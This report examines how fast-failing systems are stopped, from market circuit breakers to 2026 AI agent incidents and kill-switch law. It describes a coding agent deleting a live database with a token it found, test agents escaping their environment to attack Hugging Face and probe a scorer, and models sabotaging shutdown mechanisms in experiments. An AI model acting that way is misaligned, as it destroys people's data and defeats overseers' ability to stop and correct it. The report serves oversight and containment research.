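After the 2010 crash, exchanges began to pause trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. They later replaced these pauses, which began after a trade at a bad price, with a system called limit up-limit down. This system uses price bands to prevent trades outside a set range around the recent price, so exchanges have fewer trades to cancel.

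Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, said that the new pauses and cancellation rules had helped to limit the impact of Knight's failure (quoted in CMS's *SEC*, 2012). That is plausible for the shares whose prices moved furthest. But of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the SEC identified only 37 in which the price moved more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Limits on price movements protect the market from a faulty firm, but they will not stop the firm from losing a fortune by buying too many shares at fairly normal prices. To prevent that, the firm needs checks on its own orders.

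### Halting the whole market

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, the year after the Dow fell 22.6 per cent in one day. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13 per cent fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent threshold triggered a halt four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The table gives falls from the previous day's close, using figures from the MWCB Working Group.

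| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The market fell further after the halt on each of the four days. The Working Group still judged the halts a success, because prices became less erratic after trading resumed and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The group's members came from exchanges and trading firms, and a comparison with other days cannot show what would have happened without a halt.

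Other research is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after reopening, but that investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen most. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts, and told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that it would probably have been fine without them. The halts probably did little harm, but how much they helped is less clear.

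The halts did show that the exchanges could stop all trading at almost the same time. Each time, they halted more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 series of options. The Chicago futures exchange halted its own contracts by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in total during those delays over the four days. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived too late.

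### China's four days

China introduced its own halts on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January. That morning, it fell to the second threshold one minute after trading resumed from the first halt, according to the German broadcaster DW. SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that trading closed 29 minutes after the market opened, so investors could trade for only about 14 minutes, excluding the halt.

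The regulator suspended the system that evening. According to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), its spokesman said the halts were not the main cause of the slump, but their "negative effect" had "outweighed" the positive one. Kim, Suardi and Zhao later found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts had failed to stabilise the market and had delayed price discovery, the process by which trading arrives at a price that reflects what investors know.

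The United States had made a similar mistake. Its early thresholds were fixed numbers of points on the Dow, and by October 1997 the index had risen so far that the first one was a fall of only 4.5 per cent. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. On 27 October the market halted for half an hour and reopened, and 24 minutes later it reached the second threshold and closed for the day. In both countries the first threshold was low, the second was close to it, and reaching the second ended trading for the day. The present US thresholds are further apart, and reaching the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

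### Can an approaching halt speed up selling?

An investor who expects trading to halt has a reason to sell before it does. If many investors think this way, their selling makes a halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this could happen. In the model, investors cannot adjust their holdings when news arrives during a halt, so fewer of them want to own shares when it begins, and prices have to fall further to attract buyers. As the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt, prices swing more widely, large falls become more likely, and the chance of a halt rises faster and faster.

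Chen and colleagues then examined E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020 and found that volatility and trading volume both increased as the market approached a threshold, as the model predicts. But volatility tends to rise whenever a market falls sharply, whether or not a halt is near, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the bad news that brought the market there.

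The MWCB Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. The index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March 2020 without reaching the first threshold, and 12.18 per cent on 16 March without reaching the second. These cases show that an index nearing a threshold does not always reach it, but Chen and colleagues claim only that a halt becomes more likely, and a handful of days is too few to test that. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, the only one that closes the market for the day.

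Studies of China's four days with circuit breakers disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found it in a small group of stocks that also had individual price limits. On one measure, the pull of those limits became six times stronger when the market index came within 3 per cent of its circuit-breaker threshold. If that result is right, two safeguards that seem independent can make each other's side effects worse.

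Chen advises setting thresholds wide enough that ordinary bad news does not trigger them, and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. The futures pause in May 2010 came close to this, because it responded to a chain of automatic orders in a market that had run short of buyers. It was also so brief and hard to predict that traders had little reason to rush to sell before it.

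### Slowing trading down

Exchanges that slow trading usually do so for a different reason, which is to protect dealers from faster traders. Suppose a dealer offers a share at $10.00 and news arrives that makes it worth $10.02. A trader who reacts a few microseconds before the dealer can buy at the old price, and the dealer loses two cents. Dealers who expect such losses will charge everyone slightly more. Kirilenko and colleagues found evidence consistent with this kind of fast trading in the E-mini market on the three days before the 2010 crash. When high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in one second, the price rose in the next second and remained higher for the following 20. These traders also bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer before a price increase.

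The US exchange IEX responds to this problem by delaying incoming orders by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. This gives it time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before faster traders can trade against them at outdated prices. Some other exchanges delay only orders that would trade immediately, which gives dealers time to withdraw their offers. This protects dealers, but investors may not get the price they see.

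The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change in 2015. Exchanges would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. Traders would gain little from being a microsecond faster and would have to compete on price.

Neither measure would have done much to prevent Knight's trades. A delay of 350 microseconds postpones orders without reducing their number, so Knight could have made the same 4 million trades even if every exchange had used the delay on 1 August 2012. With auctions ten times a second, Knight's servers could have sent orders to 27,000 auctions in 45 minutes.

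Batches might have helped more in May 2010. The five-second pause worked much like a single long batch, since the exchange collected orders without matching them and then held an auction. But it lasted 50 times as long as the interval that Budish and his co-authors suggested, and it began just when buyers had almost disappeared. A tenth of a second may be long enough to remove a fast trader's advantage but too short to bring buyers back.

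A cap on trades per minute would have slowed Knight's losses, but Knight would have had to set it high enough for its normal business, and that one system handled about 1 per cent of all US share trading. The SEC pointed to a simpler control that Knight also lacked: comparing the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it.

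## How quickly have AI systems failed, and who could stop them?

Knight Capital's faulty program ran for 45 minutes before anyone halted it. Two well-documented failures of AI agents in 2026 lasted nine seconds and about four days. The company running the agents did not stop them in time in either case.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a programming tool. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent encountered a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used an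 access token, a digital key for giving commands to Railway, that it had found in an unrelated file.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed its holder to delete live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The agent erased the live database in nine seconds, and this also erased the recent backups because Railway kept them in the same volume. PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old.

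Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

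Railway eventually recovered the data, as both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete. Railway then made all deletions reversible for 48 hours, according to a daily.dev summary of its blog post. Its dashboard already allowed this, so a person who deleted the volume there would have had a grace period, but the agent's direct command had none.

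The deletion therefore turned out to be reversible, but the disruption on Saturday could not be undone. Faster detection would have prevented almost none of the loss. The loss depended on how much data Railway could recover, and for more than a day nobody knew whether it could recover all of it or none.

Crane was an injured party who had already contacted lawyers, and he blames his suppliers for most of what happened. He also quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model will usually produce a plausible explanation when asked. The main rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover deleting a storage volume. Crane is still right that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that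 the service that carries out a command has to enforce the limits.

### Four days at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off the safeguards it uses in released products to measure the models' full ability. About 1,200 agents left their test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

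The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to Hugging Face's later analysis (Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*). That is an average of two or three actions a minute, compared with nearly 1,500 trades a second at Knight. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database, groups of servers and some source code repositories (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Hugging Face found no sign that it had released any software the agents had altered. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

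Hugging Face's security staff, helped by their own AI agents, detected the attack and stopped it on their systems, but they did not know where it came from. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

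Reports conflict on when OpenAI first noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered it internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. Both could be true if the team saw the activity without connecting it to Hugging Face.

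OpenAI initially reported that the models had been fixated on obtaining the answers to the test, but two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion without knowing who the attacker was or what the motive was, whereas Knight's engineers had tried to find the cause first.

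But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. OpenAI controlled the models, and it deactivated the unreleased prototype only after the incident.

| | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Live database and recent backups deleted | Datasets, credentials and internal systems exposed |
| Duration | 9 seconds | About 4 days |
| Who noticed | The founder, within 10 minutes | Hugging Face's staff and security agents |
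| Who stopped it | Nobody | Hugging Face, on its own systems |
| What people could restore | The data, after days of disruption | Credentials and systems, but not the secrecy of copied data |

### What does it take to stop a system?

Perez argues that stopping a machine takes more than a button. Someone must also have the authority to press it, evidence that pressing it is justified, and knowledge others will accept as a reason to act. Perez turns these requirements into four questions and applies them to several technologies, beginning with the escalator.

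| Question | Escalator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | One part at a time, while others may keep running |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Developer, user and hosting company, each for its own part |
| On what evidence? | A danger that anyone can see | Mostly the company's own judgement, using records the agent may be able to alter |
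| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Mostly the developer's, though users may see the harm first |

Even on an escalator, bystanders may fail to use the emergency stop. On 27 February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Trained professionals also hesitate. Pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to climb away and try again.

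The two agent failures were hard to stop for different reasons. At PocketOS, no available control could act within nine seconds, so nobody had a chance to intervene. Hugging Face had the evidence and could block access to its own systems, but the company that could switch off the models took days to learn that it needed to.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

To see how common such cases are, Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public collection of reported harms and near harms. By May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400.

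Neither model had access to the other's answers. For each incident, both models read the database's summary and up to eight reports, then recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled disagreements personally or by applying rules registered beforehand. This process removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

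In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Either it kept running or the harm ended without intervention. Companies stopped 76 of the other 241 themselves, as when Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within a day in 2016 after it posted racist messages. Government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Automatic devices inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

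The 80 per cent figure comes from a database of things that went wrong. If a monitor halts an agent before it does any harm, nobody is likely to report it, so the share of failures that someone stops could be much higher. The database also over-represents visible harms, such as deepfakes, and half its incidents date from 2024 or later.

Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. The study therefore records no stop for a security robot that hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, though the mall took its robots out of service within days. It does record one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, although the two cases look much alike. Perez's checks suggest that such borderline judgements do not determine the overall result. The share with no stop was 83 per cent among the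 677 incidents that both models had coded identically, and about 86 per cent when Perez resolved the disputed cases the other way.

### Was the law missing, or the technology?

Perez then examined whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that nobody stopped. Perez found no case in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, Perez classified the obstacle as a lack of either the legal authority or the technical means to stop the system.

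COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. It would have been easy to switch off, but the courts that heard challenges to it let it continue, and nobody else had clear power to halt it. A Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a lorry in 2016 is an example of missing technology, because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky.

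Authority was missing in 506 of the 632 incidents and technology in 126. The table divides the incidents by type of harm and then by how independently the system acted.

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
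| Systems that were not agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

In the failures that matter most here, usually nobody had built a working way to stop the system. A law that only let officials order a halt would not have helped in most of those cases.

But this finding rests on few cases. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents. Of the 30 agent incidents in which technology was missing, only six involved software agents like the one at PocketOS. The physical harms include 18 cases in which a chatbot or similar system contributed to self-harm or gave dangerous medical advice. Perez made this breakdown after registering the study's hypotheses and describes it as exploratory.

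The overall figure of 506 to 126 depends heavily on one rule. Perez decided in advance that when people spread AI-generated content such as deepfakes through online platforms, the coders should treat the missing element as legal. Claude cites this rule in its reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 counted as technical instead, on the grounds that nobody can reliably screen out such content, the share of cases missing authority would fall from 80 per cent to about 28 per cent. Few of these cases involve physical harm or agents, so the pattern for those groups depends much less on the rule.

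Some questions were also hard to code. The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped a system in 80 per cent of the retained incidents, but about what could have stopped it in only 60 per cent, before Perez settled the disagreements. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed their answer in five. Two models can therefore make the same mistake independently, so the percentages are approximate.

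Systems with more autonomy were stopped more often. The share stopped was 32 per cent for agents, 23 per cent for systems that assisted a decision and 18 per cent for the rest. Perez cannot say whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems pose greater risks. The results are not broken down by how quickly the harm occurred, so they don't show how many of these failures were fast.

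### Do agents resist being stopped?

A capable agent might work around an attempt to halt it. Perez cites experiments on 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Most were more likely to do so when the order to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user. But the experimenters had designed these situations to provoke resistance. In a test built from more ordinary situations, the rate was about 16 per cent.

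The incident study found only two possible examples among 1,213 incidents. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither looks much like an agent planning to avoid being shut down. However, the study's data end before the Hugging Face incident, and the rarity of past examples is weak evidence of how more capable systems will behave.

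Agents can also stop too easily. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrative control because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A stop command that anyone can fake gives attackers a new way to do harm, so the system has to check who is giving it.

### What does the law require?

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop an AI system or service. These are the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Most apply to a service or a licence, and only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide a way to halt a running system.

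Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities if they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when they follow its instructions.

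Both articles leave the decision to private organisations, and no public authority may press the stop button. The Act does not define a safe state or say who may restart the system. The organisation using the system has to judge the risk, but the supplier wrote the instructions and knows far more about how the system works. Public authorities can order a supplier to correct or recall a dangerous system, and may give it up to 15 working days to comply.

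Neither article applies yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents will also fall outside these duties, because a system is high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or its maker intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the courts. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk.

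South Korea has the most direct emergency power. The head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible and nobody has to prepare. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and suppliers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies may order a suspension.

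American states have concentrated on reporting. California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither law lets the officials who receive such a report halt the model.

### An order that withdrew two models

In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw AI models, using a law written for another purpose. On 9 June Anthropic released a powerful model to the public as Claude Fable 5. It was also supplying a version with some safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, to selected security organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those among its own employees. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could not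 sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but did not disclose a specific national security threat. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The company then trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

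The episode shows that a government can have a model withdrawn within hours if a single company controls access to it. Such an order can also be blunt. In this case, a restriction on foreigners became a shutdown for every customer, and people outside the government could not assess whether the danger justified it. The technical means to withdraw the model existed, but the company and the government disagreed about the evidence and who should have the final word.

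### Bills before Congress

The leading proposal for a dedicated power is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after certain incidents. A slowdown order would in effect be a speed limit on a system already in use.

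The bill would apply to systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). A company that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or ten times as much for ignoring an emergency order.

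Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, but it probably would not have applied to that attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The 15-day deadline is also far too long for failures like the two described above, though a report could still help prevent a repeat.

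Perez identifies other gaps. The department could act only after an incident, could give orders only to the company operating the system, and would not have to set an end date or conditions for restarting it. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. But the bill is the only American proposal that would require companies to preserve the model and its records when they stop it, so that investigators could determine what happened. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes kill-switch proposals more broadly for not making clear who should act, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

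In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended; otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in 2027. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and campaigners are pressing them to take up the bill (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Before the elections, President Trump had threatened to veto legislation from a Democratic Congress.

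A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal oversight of advanced AI. In August, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add containment provisions because of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding their own incident-reporting rules. An outline that one of its sponsors published on 19 November would let states keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast found that no revised text had followed.

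### Emergency powers and fallback services

Perez would first require every company that controls part of an AI agent's operation to maintain a way of stopping that part. A government agency could then order those companies to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this power would cover companies that supply computing or carry an agent's commands to other services. Each order would have to give reasons, state the conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. Anyone affected could obtain a prompt review.

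These safeguards answer most of the objections to the June directive. Extending the power to computing companies also makes sense, because voluntary cooperation can be fragile. When companies around the world worked together against the Conficker computer worm from late 2008, one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

But an emergency order would come too late to stop a nine-second deletion, because an official first has to learn of the danger, find out which companies are involved and decide what to tell them. There might be time for that during a four-day attack, but at Hugging Face nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so the official might not have known which company to give the order to.

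Perez therefore also plans for stops that fail or come too late. Equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, would need a manual switch that anyone present could use without a password. Without AI, hospitals, banks and utilities would still have to be able to provide a minimum service, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. Existing American rules on emergency planning cover recovery from failures but do not require this.

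Fallback services help however quickly an AI system fails, and they make it safer to stop one that people depend on. At PocketOS, a separate list of the weekend's bookings would have let rental companies hand over cars on Saturday morning while Railway looked for the data. Such arrangements cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and Perez does not estimate how much. The proposals also include holding some transfers before they become final and keeping deleted data recoverable, which would give people time to undo an agent's mistake.

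## How do reversibility, monitoring and barriers limit the damage?

Holding transfers and keeping deleted data help after an agent has made a mistake. Companies can also place safeguards earlier, so that a mistake affects little or no live data.

Suppose an online pharmacy asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. Among 200,000 records, the agent finds 20,000 pairs that seem to belong to the same person. In 100 of those pairs, or 1 in 200, the records belong to different people, usually a parent and child who share a name and an address. Each wrong merge mixes up two people's payment cards, prescriptions and allergies.

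### Permissions and a trial on a copy

The pharmacy should begin by giving the agent only the permissions it needs, which are to read and merge customer records. The agent doesn't need to send emails, charge cards or access the backups. Someone has to work out in advance which permissions the agent needs, and the service that holds the data has to offer permissions this narrow and enforce them.

Even when a service offers access tokens with limited permissions, customers may not use them. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, offered tokens limited to a single project. But the agent found one that gave access to the customer's whole account, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident. Railway had not made it obvious which token to choose, and the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work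 required.

Narrow permissions would not prevent the 100 wrong merges, because the agent has permission to merge. Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a computer outage by reading logs, summarising them and messaging the staff on call. If the logs contain a secret access key, the summary may carry it into the message, and a check that examines one action at a time may find nothing wrong.

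Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a guard against such leaks on recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They looked at 29 runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have paused 18 of these actions for approval. The guard would have paused all 29, because it also pauses an agent that has read data and then tries to contact an unapproved destination. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. But it would have paused the 11 additional harmful actions only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and a replay can't show whether a person would have refused the request.

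The pharmacy can next run the merge on a copy of its records. Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, does something similar for every task. The agent's changes go to a shadow copy, its outgoing messages wait in a queue, and Cordon releases both only after checking the whole sequence of steps. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 tasks designed to end in a policy violation. Unprotected agents committed the violation every time. Defences modelled on existing tools stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Undoing a cancelled task took about 4 milliseconds.

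These were violations of existing rules. Merging a father's record with his son's may not break any rule, so the pharmacy will find the error only if it checks a sample of merged records against other evidence, such as dates of birth. The trial protects the live records only if the agent can't reach them. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

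### Small batches and a cap on the total

If the trial reveals no problem, the pharmacy can merge a small share of the pairs and wait before continuing. When a fault affects a proportion q of cases at random, the chance that the first n cases include at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 200, a first batch of 200 pairs has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong merge. A batch of 1,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance, and would contain about five wrong merges instead of 100.

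The pharmacy then has to wait long enough for the errors to show. If customers reorder their medicine once a month, almost nobody will have complained after a day. The first batch must also resemble the rest. If the agent starts with customers who live alone, it will rarely confuse a parent with a child, and the pharmacy will gain false confidence.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) uses the same kind of formula to show how rare errors add up. Suppose each merge has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an injury. Over 20,000 merges the chance of at least one injury is about 18 per cent, and over 200,000 it is about 86 per cent. A cap of 500 merges, which only a person can renew, limits the chance to about 0.5 per cent before someone checks again. The formula assumes that errors occur independently. If one flaw causes them all, a run may injure no one or many people.

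A useful cap has to limit the number of records changed, because a single database command can merge all 20,000 pairs. It has to apply to the combined changes of all the agents working on the records, since separate caps add up. The database also has to enforce the cap. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because nothing enforced it.

### Monitoring

A monitor needs evidence that something is wrong and a way to act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that failing agents often have the evidence and ignore it. The study examined 95 failed runs in which teams of agents had tried to answer questions or write programs. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven. Agents responded to some kind of problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan,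 but none of these responses fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

An AI model classified these runs, so the numbers are approximate. Where human labels existed, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs, but did not rerun any with such a reviewer. At the pharmacy, the reviewer could be a separate program that compares the dates of birth in each merged pair.

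A monitor that detects a problem may not stop it. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested a monitoring system of the same name on 1,033 invented scenarios. It detected 99.8 per cent of rule violations but blocked only about 58 per cent of attempts as they happened. One combination of existing tools detected 94 per cent and blocked 12 per cent, and another detected 69 per cent and blocked 2 per cent. Language models wrote the scenarios and graded the results, and the researchers did not test MI9 on agents doing real work. Recent models are also harder to monitor than earlier ones.

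### Stopping the agent, or reducing its powers first

The pharmacy could halt the merge automatically once three merged pairs turn out to have different dates of birth. It would have to set the threshold high enough that ordinary typing errors don't trigger a halt, and make sure the halt also cancels any work the agent has queued. The pharmacy needs no new legal authority to do this, since it controls both the agent and the records.

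A badly timed halt could still hurt someone. If the agent is stopped after moving a customer's prescriptions to the merged record but before moving her allergies, a pharmacist who opens that record will see no allergy warning. Databases can prevent this by treating each merge as a single transaction, which either completes in full or leaves both records unchanged.

Like an industrial process, an agent can be dangerous to stop abruptly. A trading agent, for example, may have made only the first of two trades that balance each other's risk. Wang and colleagues therefore designed MI9 to reduce an agent's powers in steps:

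1. The agent keeps working, but the system records more of its activity and requires a person's approval for risky decisions.
2. The agent may finish its current task but may not make new plans.
3. The agent loses some of its tools, or may read data but not change it.
4. The agent moves to an isolated environment, where its commands receive realistic responses but have no outside effect.

Ending the run is the last resort. A pharmacy agent that can only read records could still list the pairs it had merged, which would help staff repair them.

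*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a similar sequence, from slowing an agent's commands to a permanent kill switch. It also suggests setting targets for how quickly a halt must work. For example, a hospital might require its system to stop unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The paper includes a plan for testing these ideas but no results.

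The first response should depend on the worst thing the agent can still do. An agent that might delete live data should lose that power immediately, even if it keeps its other powers. Starting with the mildest step is a mistake if the agent's next action could be irreversible. Closer observation would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the deletion took nine seconds.

### Restoring, compensating and effects that last

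Once the agent has stopped, the pharmacy has to repair the damage. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what people can do afterwards. The examples here are from the pharmacy.

| Class | What people can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to undo | The agent lists possible duplicates |
| Restorable | Bring back the exact earlier state | The agent merges two records, and the pharmacy has saved both originals |
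| Compensable | Reach an acceptable state at a known cost | The pharmacy charges the wrong card and refunds the money |
| Hard to recover | Repair the damage with human help or open-ended effort | A customer loses access to her account and has to prove her identity |
| Irreversible | Nothing that would recall the effect | A stranger receives a list of her medicines |

According to Waghmare and Sufi, restoring an earlier state exactly has three requirements: someone must have saved that state in full, whoever restores it must already have the power to do so without help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. For example, if a merged record puts the wrong address on a parcel, the third requirement is no longer met once a courier collects it.

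Waghmare and Sufi applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115, or 57 per cent, irreversible. They drafted these labels with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. Only 75 of the 148 ratings in this review matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. The draft may therefore understate the problem, although Sufi's ratings were not independent either.

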